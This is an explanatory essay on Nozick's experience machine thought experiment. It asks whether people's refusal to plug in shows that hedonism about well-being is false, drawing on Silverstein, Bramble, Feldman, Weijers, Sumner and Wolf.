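# Does Refusing the Experience Machine Show Anything About Well-Being?

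## What is the experience machine, and what does well-being mean?

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives a person any experiences they choose while they float in a tank, unaware that none of it is real. In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked readers whether they would spend their lives in one, expecting them to refuse. Most people do refuse, both in surveys and in lecture halls. Many philosophers have taken this as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain in themselves make a life good or bad for the person living it. They argue that a hedonist would have to recommend the machine, and that life in it is plainly not the best a person could have.

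Nozick's influential passage on the experience machine fills only four paragraphs of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a book of political philosophy. Feldman (2011), in *What We Learn from the Experience Machine*, says it looks like a digression from the book's main argument. Nozick used it to argue that until we know what matters to people besides their experiences, we cannot assume that animals' feelings are the only limit on what we may do to them. Philosophers then used the machine in debates about well-being. By 2000 it was often the only argument against classical hedonism in anthologies of moral philosophy, as Silverstein (2000) observed in *In Defense of Happiness*.

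Opinion has since shifted. In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) reports that many philosophers now deny that the machine counts against hedonism at all. Lin thinks it gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* criticizes the habit of dismissing hedonism after a quick run through the thought experiment as bad method.

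### Two versions of the machine

In the 1974 version, you float in a tank while "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate your brain through electrodes, so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. If you worry about missing something worth having, you can pick from a large library of experiences, which businesses have compiled by studying other people's lives. You choose two years of experiences at a time, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While you are inside, you believe everything is really happening.

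Nozick ruled out two easy reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so you need not stay outside to look after them, and he told readers to ignore who would service the machines. You might feel some distress after deciding to plug in and before doing so, but a few bad moments matter little compared with a lifetime of bliss.

Nozick suggested three reasons to refuse. First, we want to do certain things, and the experience of doing them is no substitute. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind nor witty, but an "indeterminate blob". Third, the machine confines us to a world made by humans, with no contact with any deeper reality. Nozick then tried to fix these problems by imagining a transformation machine, which turns you into the sort of person you want to be, and a result machine, which produces in the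 world whatever effects you would have produced. He thought that people would still hold back, and that what disturbs us most is that such machines live our lives for us. Perhaps, he wrote, we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

Little of this is about benefit. For example, people wish to make a difference in the world, which the result machine would satisfy. But someone who wants to cure a disease may want this for the sake of the sick, without thinking it would make their own life go better.

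Fifteen years later, in *The Examined Life*, Nozick retold the story with several changes, including that you now program the rest of your life and enter for good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the length of the stay the most relevant difference between the versions. That slightly overstates the change, because the 1974 text already asked about plugging in "for life" and only divided that life into two-year programs. Removing the breaks still makes the thought experiment a better test of hedonism, because a hedonist could refuse the 1974 machine on the ground that the breaks would be unpleasant. In a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 9% of those who refused that machine gave reasons such as that coming out every two years would be depressing.

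"Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" now provide the machines and offer them to everyone, so again nobody needs you to stay outside. You will not remember having entered, so knowing that a machine produced your pleasures won't spoil them. If you like uncertainty, an optional random device will supply some.

Nozick also set aside whether you can know that you are not already in such a machine, whether the experiences in it might amount to a real world of their own, and whether the machine is better than a life of torture. He didn't want readers to work out their answer from a theory they already held, since a theory that decides every case in advance can never fail a test. He asked readers who said yes to check whether their first impulse had been no, and whether they had then changed their answer because they thought only experiences could matter.

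The largest change is in the question, which in 1974 was mainly whether you would plug in. In 1989 Nozick called it "a question of value" and asked whether plugging in would be "the very best life, or tie for being best." The new question is about the quality of the life on offer rather than the reader's choice, as a theory of well-being requires. But the phrase leaves open *for whom* the life is best. A life might be best because it does the most for the person who lives it, because it is the most admirable, or because it does the most for everyone else.

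Nozick's 1989 text gives a second example, without a machine. He wrote that few of us would wish for our children a life full of satisfactions that all rested on deceptions they would never detect. In such a life, critics praise their art but snicker behind their backs, their apparently faithful spouse has secret affairs, and their own apparently loving children detest them. This example bears more directly on a person's own good, because parents usually wish for a child what they think would be good for the child.

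Nozick did not object to such machines in themselves, since a short spell in one might teach you something or give acceptable pleasures in limited doses. He found a machine that gave everybody the same shared illusion less objectionable than a private one, but still objectionable. He wrote that connection with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", so the machine's fault is not simply that it fails to give us what we desire. This separates his view from desire theory, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want.

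### The objection to hedonism

Nozick never set out his case as premises and a conclusion. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, a survey article that shares Nozick's title, reduces it to three lines:

1. Plugging in would not be best for the person who does it.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for that person.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The third line follows from the first two. The second relies on the machine's ability to match any balance of pleasure over pain that a life outside could offer. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, grants that an extremely pleasant real life might in theory tie with a life in the machine. She thinks this very unlikely, and since the machine is much more dependable, it would still be the better choice for anyone who accepted hedonism and cared only about their own good. Because a tie is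 possible, a critic must show that some real life would be better for the person than life in the machine, not just as good.

On Bramble's reading, Nozick gives no argument for the first line. He relies on readers to find it obvious once they have imagined the choice, and even some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism admit that they find it obvious.

Hedonism here is a theory of well-being, or what benefits people. Silverstein distinguishes it from psychological hedonism, on which people only ever desire or pursue pleasure, and from rational hedonism, on which pleasure is the only thing anyone has reason to pursue. A person who knowingly turns down a lifetime of bliss looks like a straightforward counterexample to psychological hedonism, unless some hidden pursuit of pleasure explains the refusal. If the refusal is reasonable, it also counts against rational hedonism. The refusal is harder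 to use against hedonism about well-being, because someone can accept that theory and also believe that people want, and have reason to want, many things that do them no good.

The machine threatens other mental state theories besides hedonism. A mental state theory is any view on which well-being depends only on a person's experiences. Kawall (1999) writes in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being* that these theories share the claim that an event with no impact on a person's mental life can have no impact on her well-being. A mental state theorist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a life go better, as long as the benefit comes through the winner's experiences, such as pleasure. The valuable experience need not be pleasure. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people are better off when they *believe* that they are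 getting what they want, whether or not they are.

This breadth made Nozick's case new. Earlier critics had mostly disagreed with hedonists about which states of mind are worth having. Hawkins mentions Sigmund Freud, who in his final illness preferred thinking in torment to taking drugs that would dull his mind. If that choice made sense for him, pleasure is not the only valuable state of mind. But thinking clearly is also a state of mind, and the machine could supply it. Nozick's objection, if it works, counts against every theory of this type, whichever experiences it counts as good.

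### A person's own good

Well-being is how good a life is for the person living it. "Welfare" and "a person's own good" mean the same thing, and philosophers use the adjective "prudential" for whatever concerns well-being. In this sense, "prudential" doesn't imply caution as it does in everyday use, so a reckless voyage has prudential value if it would make your life go better for you.

The important word in the definition is "for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Vermeer painting's serenity, which is a good quality but is not good *for* the painting. A life can also have good qualities that don't benefit the person living it. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, lists moral goodness, meaning and excellence alongside well-being as ways a life can be good, and points out that mastering a difficult activity can reduce a person's well-being. Conversely, in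 Silverstein's example, enjoying a rival's misfortune may make your life better for you even though it is morally reprehensible.

Theories of well-being are also theories of what is good for people in itself, rather than because of what it leads to. A hedonist can still recommend friendship, health and knowledge as sources of pleasure. To test whether something is good in itself, Heathwood suggests imagining that a person gets it without its usual effects. Winning the lottery, for example, looks worthless if the winner immediately loses all the money in a bad investment. The experience machine roughly reverses this test. It keeps the pleasures that friendship and achievement usually bring but removes the friends and achievements, so that we can ask whether the person has lost anything.

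The word *lost* could mean more than one thing here. Suppose a mother turns down a job abroad that she has wanted for years, because her son is settled at school and the move would hurt him. She knows that she would have loved the work, that her life would have gone better for her, and that any guilt would have faded. She thinks that taking the job would be best for her, but that she should stay. Her judgement that she should stay is made all things considered, which means it weighs prudential reasons, those concerning her own good, together with every other kind. In this case the other reasons outweigh her own good, so her refusal doesn't show that the job would have been bad for her.

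Someone might object that she does benefit, since she gets what she values most, her son's happiness. Kawall replies that this turns sacrifice into mere prudence. We admire people who give up their own good for others because they do give it up, and if every commitment people act on counted as part of their own good, there would be no such sacrifice to admire. This is a strong point about ordinary thought, but it does not prove that she gains nothing, because she might lose on balance and still be somewhat better off for her son's doing well. The case does show that what is best for her can differ from what she has most reason to do.

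A few philosophers distrust the first of these notions. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that to call pleasure "good for me" can only mean that the pleasure I get is good, or that my getting it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that this leaves out what is special about well-being, which is that it is good for individuals. The mother has no trouble with the idea of something being good for someone when she thinks about the job.

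If she is offered Nozick's machine and refuses, she is deciding what to do, and she may consider everything she considered about the job abroad. Nozick says that other people can plug in too, which removes one sort of reason for staying out, the need to look after them, but other reasons remain. Hawkins writes that she would refuse because she could not bear not knowing what happened to the people she loves, and that she would want to know this whether or not it was good for her. Hawkins is not a hedonist and tends to think that such knowledge is good for her, but she concedes that her wanting it does not show that it is.

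Kawall finds a "large gap" between the claim that people value things besides their own states of mind and the claim that their well-being consists in anything besides those states. The reply to Nozick's objection starts from that gap. A refusal to plug in might express any of a person's values, including moral values, aesthetic values and curiosity about how things turn out. Unless we can tell that it expresses a judgement about the person's own good, it does not support the claim that plugging in would not be best for them.

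## How is a refusal supposed to show what is good for a person?

When people turn down the machine, they show that they care about something besides their own experiences. Silverstein, who defends hedonism, accepts this. But he rejects the inference from what people care about to what is good for them. He thinks it looks safe only because Nozick uses "matters" for both.

### Two senses of "matters"

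If you say that it matters to you whether it rains today, you probably mean that you have hopes that depend on the weather. If you say that philosophy is all that matters in life, you may be making a claim about well-being, namely that a life goes well only through doing philosophy. Silverstein finds both uses in Nozick's 1989 text and sets out the argument there in three lines:

1. We care about other things besides how our lives feel from the inside.
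2. So how a life feels from the inside is not all that matters about it.
3. So there is more to a good life than feeling happy.

Line 2 follows from line 1 if "matters" means that we care about something, but line 3 follows from line 2 only if it means that something is good for the person whose life it is. No single meaning makes both steps valid. Assuming that whatever we care about is also good for us would connect the two meanings, but that is what the hedonist denies.

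Rivera-López, in *What Does Nozick's Experience Machine Argument Really Prove?*, distinguishes what people desire from how their welfare is measured. He imagines a community that worships a stone totem but has to emigrate and leave it behind. If welfare is measured by mental states alone, the members are no worse off when the totem is later destroyed and they never find out. But a promise never to tell them of its destruction would not comfort them, because they want the totem to stand. Similarly, a woman who wants to write a great novel wants to know that she has really written it. While she is deciding about the machine, she knows it won't give her this, so she can refuse even if her welfare depends only on her mental states.

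Kawall makes a similar point about a stamp collector who treasures his stamps for themselves and not as a means to pleasure. A mental state theorist can accept this and still say that the hobby, like the Nobel Prize, benefits him only through its effects on his mental life. Kawall thinks the philosopher James Griffin misrepresents mental state theories by suggesting that they cannot allow for such a collector. Under these theories, the things we value can affect our well-being only through our mental lives, but we can value anything for any reason.

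The totem and stamp examples show that mental state theories are consistent with what people want, but not that the theories are true. If a reader thinks the community is worse off when its totem falls, the examples give them no reason to think otherwise.

### From desires to well-being

A critic of hedonism could repair the argument with a premise that links what people want to what is good for them. Silverstein agrees that some link must exist, because any account of a good life has to start from the lives that people want. He tries three versions of the premise.

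The simplest answer is a crude desire theory, which holds that satisfying whatever desires people happen to have is good for them. If it is true, people who want to stay out of the machine would be worse off in it, at least in that respect. Silverstein rejects the theory, quoting Griffin's observation that people often get what they most wanted and end up no better off, or even worse off. Most philosophers who use the machine against hedonism also reject it, so they can't rely on it here. Bramble reports that some critics add that an argument built on the theory would beg the question, because hedonists don't accept that satisfying desires is good in itself.

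Even if desires don't make up our well-being, they may still prove what it contains. Individuals make mistakes, so Silverstein considers only the desires that nearly everyone shares, such as the desire to stay out of the machine. But nearly everyone also wants to be rich, and some people live good lives without wealth. They may want more money, but they don't lack well-being just because they never get it.

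People want money for what it buys, so the critic can respond by restricting the proof to things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake. Contact with reality seems to qualify, since Nozick says we don't want it simply as a more reliable way of getting pleasure.

Against this version, Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes enormously addictive by adding a chemical. Soon almost everyone has a constant craving to smoke. The smokers neglect the rest of their lives and are unhappy as a result. They don't understand the craving, and satisfying it brings them no pleasure, only the desire for another cigarette. They want smoking for its own sake. When the American Cancer Society offers them a proven cure, which would free them to pursue other things, including happiness, they turn it down because they no longer care about those things. If near-universal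 desires for things in themselves proved what is good for people, smoking would be the only good thing in these people's lives, which is very hard to believe.

One might object that such a world is impossible because satisfying a desire always brings some pleasure. Silverstein replies that if desire and happiness are so closely tied, the difference between desire theories and hedonism starts to disappear. The objection also seems psychologically doubtful, since some addicts still crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

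The smoking example shows that shared desires don't *prove* what is good for us. It does much less to undermine the claim that desires are evidence, and Silverstein agrees. He calls desires fallible indicators of well-being and thinks our preferences can still help us find what makes us happy. An indicator that is wrong under known conditions can still be useful elsewhere. In the cigarette world, we know why the desire misleads, because the chemical would have produced the craving whether or not smoking did anyone any good. To dismiss the desire for reality in the same way, a hedonist would have to find a similar cause for it.

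The example also depends on a judgement that does not come from the smokers' desires. All of their desires favour smoking, but we look at the lives they lead and decide that it does them no good. If we can do this, a critic of hedonism can claim to judge the well-being of the person in the tank in the same way, without relying on what anyone wants.

### The best explanation of a refusal

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also concludes that no valid proof leads from what most people value to what is good for them. It finds a different argument more convincing, one that reasons from the refusal to its best explanation, as a doctor reasons from a fever to an infection. Weijers and Vanessa Schouten published a detailed version in 2013, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) used again in a talk criticizing a later variant of the machine. Slightly simplified, it runs:

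1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say that they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them for its own sake is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves.
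6. Therefore, it is rational to believe that hedonism is false.

The argument also assumes that it is rational to believe the best explanation of what we observe. Its conclusion is only about what it is rational to believe, so a few misguided desires would not refute it. Weijers and Nicholls grant that people can care about the wrong things, and that "the vast majority of reasonable people" is an arbitrary standard. They still find the standard useful, since ethics has to rely on judgements about value at some point.

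The argument uses the rule twice, first to infer from people's preference that they care about reality, and then to infer from their caring that reality is good for them. A critic can accept one inference and reject the other.

Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, rejects the inference from preference to caring. He thinks that status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, better explains the refusal. In his own thought experiment, you learn that you have been living in an experience machine, and you take a pill that brings you out. Reality turns out to be much the same but a little less enjoyable, and nearly all your friends and family are in machines or don't exist. You can stay, or take another pill that sends you back and erases your memory of having left. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine here than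 in Nozick's case, although the choice is still between a real life and a life in the machine.

However, this comparison changes more than the status quo. Someone who goes back might do so because she is attached to the people she knew there, which is neither a bias nor indifference to reality. Weijers also cites small studies by the philosopher Felipe De Brigard, who told participants that they were already in a machine. Among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to leave and half chose to stay. Hawkins points out that the machine life in these studies was the participant's ordinary life so far, with its usual mixture of good and bad. We therefore can't learn from the answers whether people think the *best* life a machine could provide is the best life for them.

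Those who reply that people refuse for reasons other than their own good don't dispute the inference from preference to caring. They agree that most people care about reality for its own sake, but think this is because a real life has some other kind of value, such as moral or aesthetic value. The Internet Encyclopedia first presents the argument as showing that reality is "intrinsically valuable" and only afterwards that it is "intrinsically *prudentially* valuable". The added word matters because a hedonist about well-being can agree that reality is valuable in itself, as long as it isn't valuable in itself *for the person*. The instruction in line 2 to ignore responsibilities to others removes only some of the other kinds of value.

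To defend line 4, a critic of hedonism has to show that benefit is the better explanation. It clearly is for some desires. People want to enjoy themselves, and the natural explanation is that enjoyment is good for them. But Rivera-López mentions people who want their great-great-grandchildren to be happy, or humanity to survive the next 200 years, and it would be odd to explain these desires by a benefit that the person will receive after death. The disagreement is about whether the desire for a real life is more like the desire for enjoyment or more like these others. The refusal can't settle this, because people would turn down the machine in either case.

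Silverstein has another explanation, which he takes from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. When things regularly make us happy, we learn to want them for their own sake. Deception almost always ends in suffering, so we come to want contact with reality for its own sake, and we go on wanting it even in an imaginary case where deception would be painless. If this is right, we can explain our desire for reality without supposing that reality is good for us in itself.

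The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this explanation requires psychological hedonism, which the refusals seem to refute. The objection misses Silverstein's point, which is that our desires come from experiences of happiness. He expressly denies that they all aim at it. His explanation also doesn't require happiness to be their only source, as long as it is a major one.

Bramble's questions about the explanation are harder to answer. Even if experience has taught me to want contact with reality, how does wanting it make me feel that it is good for people in general? And if desires distort our judgements about well-being, which of those judgements can we still trust? A hedonist must be able to trust at least the judgement that happiness is good for people.

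Silverstein goes further and suggests that hedonism best explains why all our desires lead back to happiness. His own cigarette case makes this look doubtful, because the smokers' cravings all lead back to the chemical, and nobody would conclude that the chemical is good for them.

### What Nozick meant to show

Philosophers disagree about whether Nozick himself argued against hedonism from what people want or choose. In *What we learn from the experience machine*, Feldman compares the 1974 passage to a Rorschach inkblot test because readers find such different arguments in it. He points out that Nozick never mentions welfare, well-being or intrinsic value there, and writes instead about what "matters to us", what is "important to us", what we desire and what we would choose. To Feldman, this suggests a psychological claim, that people value more than their experiences. He describes the reading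 on which Nozick is refuting hedonism about well-being as "possibly an interesting argument; definitely not in the text."

Bramble thinks that Nozick did mean to refute it, and that the question about choosing only helps readers see that life in the machine would not be best for them. On this reading, the evidence is their judgement about that life rather than their refusal, so it doesn't matter if some people refuse because they dislike wires or fear a power cut. Silverstein's objection to the step from what people care about to what is good for them would not apply either.

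Bramble's main evidence is Nozick's 1989 remark that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it. Nozick adds that its importance "is why we desire it". This rules out the crude desire theory that Silverstein tested as a way of completing the argument.

Feldman concedes that Nozick's later remarks tend to support a reading like Bramble's, and that even in 1974 "matters to us" might have meant "is good for us". Bramble adds that it is more charitable to attribute the interesting argument to Nozick, since the alternatives Feldman considers are bad. Bramble seems right that in the 1989 text Nozick was making a claim about value and not just about psychology. But in writing "important whether or not we desire it", Nozick does not say *for whom* reality is important, or in what way. A great painting might be worth preserving whether or not anyone wants to preserve it, and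 not because doing so would make anyone's life go better. Nozick's statement rules out the view that contact with reality matters only because we desire it, but leaves open whether that contact benefits the person who has it.

Bramble also offers himself as an example. He finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for a person, yet he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. If he is right about himself, a person can have the judgement without the desire, and explaining where the desire comes from would not explain the judgement away.

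### What a choice can reveal

Suppose a woman's real life would give her 60 points of well-being and a life in the machine would give her 100. Her real life also has other kinds of value, which she puts at 50 and which the machine would not provide. She refuses the machine because her real life totals 110 and the machine offers only 100. She has made no mistake and has acted on what she cares about, but she gives up 40 points of her own well-being.

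Suppose another woman's real life is worth 105 to her and has other value of only 5. She also compares 110 with 100 and refuses, but in her case the real life is better for her. Someone who saw only the two refusals could not tell which woman's real life was better for her. Each refusal shows that one total is larger than another, but not how much of the larger total is the woman's own good.

If an experimenter offered the two women better and better machine lives, both would switch when the machine life passed 110. The experimenter would learn the exact total but not how it divides between well-being and other values. It helps more to take other values away, as Nozick does when he lets everyone else plug in too. Suppose that this reduces the first woman's other values from 50 to 42. Her real life now comes to 102, and she still refuses. The machine life is better for her by 40, so she will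 keep refusing it unless her other values fall below 40.

The numbers work only if she can put every kind of value on one scale and add them up. People may not decide like this. Someone might think that abandoning her family is ruled out, however good the machine is. Then we would learn even less about her well-being from her refusal.

Kawall imagines an offer that involves no machine. You could have an extremely happy and productive life that would also make other people happier, but you would have to leave your home, family and friends and never see them again. He expects most people to refuse. The life offered is entirely real, so their refusal can't be a sign that contact with reality is good for them. Kawall concludes that people would turn down almost any life, inside a machine or outside it, that required them to abandon their commitments.

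A refusal can still be evidence about a person's good, but its strength depends on how many people would refuse even if reality were not good for them in itself. Suppose that 80% would refuse in that case, because of their other values, and that 90% would refuse if reality were good for them in itself. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing one person refuse, be only about 53% confident that reality is good for people in itself. If the 80% were instead 10%, the same refusal should make them 90% confident. So a hedonist who appeals to other values has to say that those values are strong and common enough to make most people refuse.

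According to Hawkins, we can treat a refusal as a judgment on hedonism only if the person recognises that, if only experiences count, the machine offers them the best life, and then decides based only on their own welfare. To check that they had done so, we would need to know which of their desires concern their own good. But Hawkins thinks that we can't sort the desires in advance without a theory of well-being, and that starting with one would beg the question against the hedonist.

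This is too strict for some desires. A father who stays out of the machine to spare his children grief is acting for their sake, and we can tell that without first deciding what well-being is. Hawkins is right about ambiguous desires, such as her own wish to know what happens to the people she loves, because theories of well-being disagree about whether knowing this is good for her.

If Bramble's reading of Nozick is correct, critics of hedonism can ask whether being in the machine would be best for someone, whether you, a loved one or a stranger, instead of asking what people would choose. Bramble says that most people still answer no. To answer the new question in the first woman's case, people need to compare 60 with 100, but those who say that the real life is better for her may still be comparing 110 with 100.

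## What reasons besides their own good might people have for refusing?

The woman who gave up 40 points of well-being to stay out of the machine did so because her real life had other value, which she put at 50. Anyone who explains her refusal this way needs to say what that other value is. Philosophers have proposed duties to other people, beauty, human excellence and meaning. In each case, a critic of hedonism can try to change the story so that the reason no longer applies, and see whether people still refuse.

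If people still refuse once a reason is removed, that reason may still have been strong enough by itself. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, says that the decision to stay out soon comes to seem "overdetermined", meaning that people have more reasons for it than they need. He is thinking of power failures and sadistic operators, but the same holds for values. Suppose a father would refuse for his children's sake alone, and would also refuse just because he finds the tank degrading. If you take his children out of the story, he still refuses, and you might wrongly conclude that they played no part in his original refusal.

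### Duties to other people

Silverstein thinks moral value is perhaps the most obvious thing missing from life in the machine. People who are plugged in can't work for a political cause, repay a debt or help anyone in need, and many of us find it repugnant to abandon everyone we know. Nozick responded by letting everyone else plug in too, and Silverstein thinks this solves the problem. He argues that if everyone is in a machine, our obligation to help others no longer matters, because if hedonism is true, we could do nothing for them that the machines aren't already doing.

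He assumes that everyone *is* in a machine, but Nozick supposed only that everyone *could* be. Feldman objects that, even on Nozick's supposition, people would still be bound by their promises and have duties to those who decide to stay out. Suppose a man promised his sister that he would bring up her daughter if she died. She has died, and the girl, now twelve, wants nothing to do with the machines. He is still bound by his promise, even though she could plug in. Many people would be in a similar position. Since most people say they would refuse, anyone who plugged in could expect to leave relatives behind.

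A critic of hedonism could reply by stipulating that everyone else has already plugged in. This removes far more of the reasons for refusing that don't concern your own good, because you can no longer let down any living person who relies on you. You may still have promised someone who has since died that you would finish a book or look after a grave, and you might think that someone ought to keep humanity going. Few people are likely to refuse for reasons like these, so Silverstein's verdict is about right for this stricter version, though not for Nozick's.

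Silverstein also assumes that hedonism is true, which the person making the choice may not accept. A mother might stay out of the machine because she thinks her son would be better off with a real mother than with a perfect imitation. She is acting for his sake, so we can't infer from her refusal what she thinks is good for *her*. But she has made a judgement about her son's well-being that hedonists reject, so they can hardly treat it as a moral reason with no bearing on their theory.

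Someone who accepts hedonism might still have to refuse. A hedonistic utilitarian, for example, also believes that each of us should do whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone equally. Suppose that she and two friends would each get 60 units of happiness outside the machine and 100 inside. If she plugs in and they stay out, the total is 220, but if she stays out and persuades both of them to plug in, it is 260. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that plugging in would be morally right for her only if every other sentient being were already in a machine and she had no obligations to future generations. Sentient beings are those that can feel, so the first condition might include animals.

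A utilitarian with a talent for persuasion might agree that the machine would be best for her and refuse it anyway. Few of the people who refuse are like her. Her case proves only that a person can refuse the machine and be a hedonist about well-being without contradiction.

Some moral disapproval doesn't depend on anyone needing help. The Internet Encyclopedia observes that, by ordinary moral standards, plugging in is self-indulgent, and making a real difference is better than seeming to make one. A person who holds these standards may still disapprove of plugging in after everyone else has done it. Readers also don't always accept the changes that philosophers make to the story. Some survey participants mention their responsibilities to others even though Nozick's text says that others can plug in too. The Encyclopedia compares them to jurors, who may be unable to suspend their moral judgement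 of a crime even when instructed to.

### Alone in the world

A more drastic version of the case leaves the person alone in the world. A disease has killed every other sentient creature, and the last woman alive finds a working machine. She has nobody to help, persuade or abandon, and no later generations to consider. Even a hedonistic utilitarian would now tell her to plug in, because hers is the only happiness left to increase.

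However, the disease has also taken away most of what she would miss in the machine. Critics of hedonism usually count friendship and love among the things that are good for people, and she can no longer have either, though the machine would simulate them. She can write a novel, but nobody will read it. If she plugs in, a hedonist can't infer that people in the original case refuse out of duty, because a critic of hedonism might expect her to plug in too. The critic can say that contact with reality is good for her, but not good enough to make up for forty years alone.

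We would learn more from a refusal that duty to others can't explain. Suppose a woman loves astronomy and has a good telescope. The machine would let her seem to make one great discovery after another, among admiring colleagues, but she refuses because she wants to find out what is actually up there. Her own good might explain her refusal, but so might curiosity, or the thought that studying the stars is a better way for a human being to spend her time than floating in a tank.

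### Beauty and excellence

Silverstein says that we attribute aesthetic value to things we find attractive or admirable, and that a life in the machine strikes us as neither. A woman might not want her life story to consist of fifty years in a tank, much as she would not want a novel to end with the hero waking from a dream. Perfectionist value depends instead on how far a life develops what is central to human nature, so what the machine takes away depends on what human nature is. Silverstein's example is Karl Marx, who thought that human beings are by nature productive and social. An excellent life would then include work and the company of other people, and a person in the tank has neither.

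Sumner treats these, along with morality and well-being, as separate dimensions of a life's value. A life can do well on one and badly on another, just as a house can be beautiful but badly heated. He asks whether we might sometimes judge that a life full of illusion is "going very nicely for its subject" but is unworthy of a human being. If so, he suggests, the lesson of the machine may be that "welfare tracks only one dimension of the value of a life," not that mental state theories are wrong about welfare. People who prefer the real life would then be right that it is better, and mistaken only if they concluded that it was better *for them*.

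Railton (1989), in *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*, makes a similar distinction. Some things are important to me because they make my life go well, and others because they give my life some other kind of value, whether "for myself or others". This other kind of value can therefore be value for myself. A scientist, for example, may value her own life as a contribution to knowledge without thinking that the contribution benefits her. Railton is not a hedonist, but according to Silverstein he thinks that hedonists have a strong argument here.

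Goldsworthy (1992), in *Well-Being and Value*, distinguishes what is good for John from what is good "simpliciter", or simply good. Silverstein cites him for a version of the same argument, on which our reaction to the machine may concern what is simply good. For example, you could think the world is better if it contains John's real struggles rather than his imaginary triumphs, without thinking this is better for John.

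Silverstein quotes Sumner's suggestion to defend hedonism, but Sumner himself finds the suggestion "difficult to accept". He asks you to suppose you discover that your achievements, or other people's feelings about you, were an elaborate deception. You would probably be hurt and angry, and Sumner thinks the only explanation is that you cared how things actually were, not just how they seemed. He adds that this preference seems to bear directly on how well your life is going for you, so it belongs to well-being and not to some other dimension.

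The anger is weak evidence for this, because we get angry with people who wrong us even when they do us no harm. The hurt is harder to explain. Suppose a mathematician learns at seventy that the proof that made her name contains an error. Nobody has wronged her, but she might well feel that part of her life had gone badly. A hedonist can answer that she is worse off only now, because she is unhappy only now, and that what she regrets about the earlier years is having achieved less than she thought. Sumner's explanation seems more natural, which is some reason to accept it, but it does not rule out the hedonist's.

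Nozick tried to rewrite the story so that duty gave people no reason to refuse. Silverstein thinks the same can't be done for beauty and excellence, because our intuitions about them are too closely intertwined with our intuitions about well-being. A simpler obstacle is that these reasons depend on what life in the tank is itself like, whereas moral reasons mostly concern other people, so a storyteller can remove them by changing what happens to those people. If a life in the tank is ugly or unworthy, that is because it is passive and illusory, and a machine without the passivity and illusion would no longer be an experience machine.

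Changing the story can remove some of these reasons for refusing. Nozick's transformation machine would make you truly brave or kind, which restores some excellence of character. Silverstein also mentions an observation by Thomas Hurka, a philosopher known for his work on perfectionism, that on some accounts of human nature the machine takes nothing away. If our nature is to reason, as Aristotle perhaps thought, someone who works out a proof in the tank is doing what human beings do best. But if the neuropsychologists in Nozick's story supply your thoughts as well as your satisfaction, the reasoning isn't yours.

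An example of Sumner's could support the idea that people are judging a life's beauty or excellence. He imagines spending an occasional evening on the holodeck, a room in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* that simulates whatever its users want. He thinks it "excessively puritanical" to insist that the real world would always have been better for us that evening. If we object to a lifetime of illusion but not to an evening of it, perhaps we are judging the life as a whole, as we would judge a story. But a critic of hedonism can explain the difference just as easily by saying that an evening's fun may outweigh losing a few hours of contact with reality, whereas a lifetime in the machine means losing all of it.

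### Meaning and love

Some reasons for refusing are neither moral nor self-interested, and don't have much to do with beauty or excellence. Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, complains that philosophers tend to overlook them because they sort all reasons into self-interest and duty. When she visits her brother in hospital, helps a friend move a sofa or stays up all night sewing her daughter's butterfly costume, she doesn't believe that it is better for her or that she has a duty to do it. She acts out of love, and calls such reasons "reasons of love". She thinks people can have them towards activities too, and writes of struggling to improve a philosophy article, "I do not know or care whether it is best for me".

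Letting everyone else plug in does little to remove these reasons. It is meant to free people from a duty to look after others, but the mother sewing the costume had no such duty. She could agree that her daughter would have more splendid costumes in a machine and still want to make this one and see her wear it.

Wolf does not think all such reasons are good ones, because people can love the wrong things. On her account, a life is meaningful when a person loves things that are worthy of love and actively engages with them. Those things must have some value that doesn't depend on her caring about them. In the machine, a person may care as much as ever, but the friend she seems to comfort does not exist, and the peace treaty she seems to negotiate doesn't end any war.

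Wolf tests her account on Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. In a variation by the philosopher Richard Taylor, the gods take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thinks Sisyphus's existence is now exceptionally good. Wolf thinks his life still lacks something desirable because nothing ever comes of his efforts, even though it may feel as good to him as a life can.

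Sisyphus rolls a real stone up a real hill. If his life still lacks something that a life in the machine lacks, then contact with reality isn't all that the machine leaves out. People who refuse the machine may want to do something worthwhile, and may value reality mainly because they can't do that anywhere else. But Wolf struggles to imagine how anyone could find stone-rolling fulfilling unless he was deluded about its value or had lost some of his intelligence, and she thinks delusion is more plausible. That complicates the comparison, because Sisyphus would then have a false belief too, though about what his activity is worth rather than whether it is happening.

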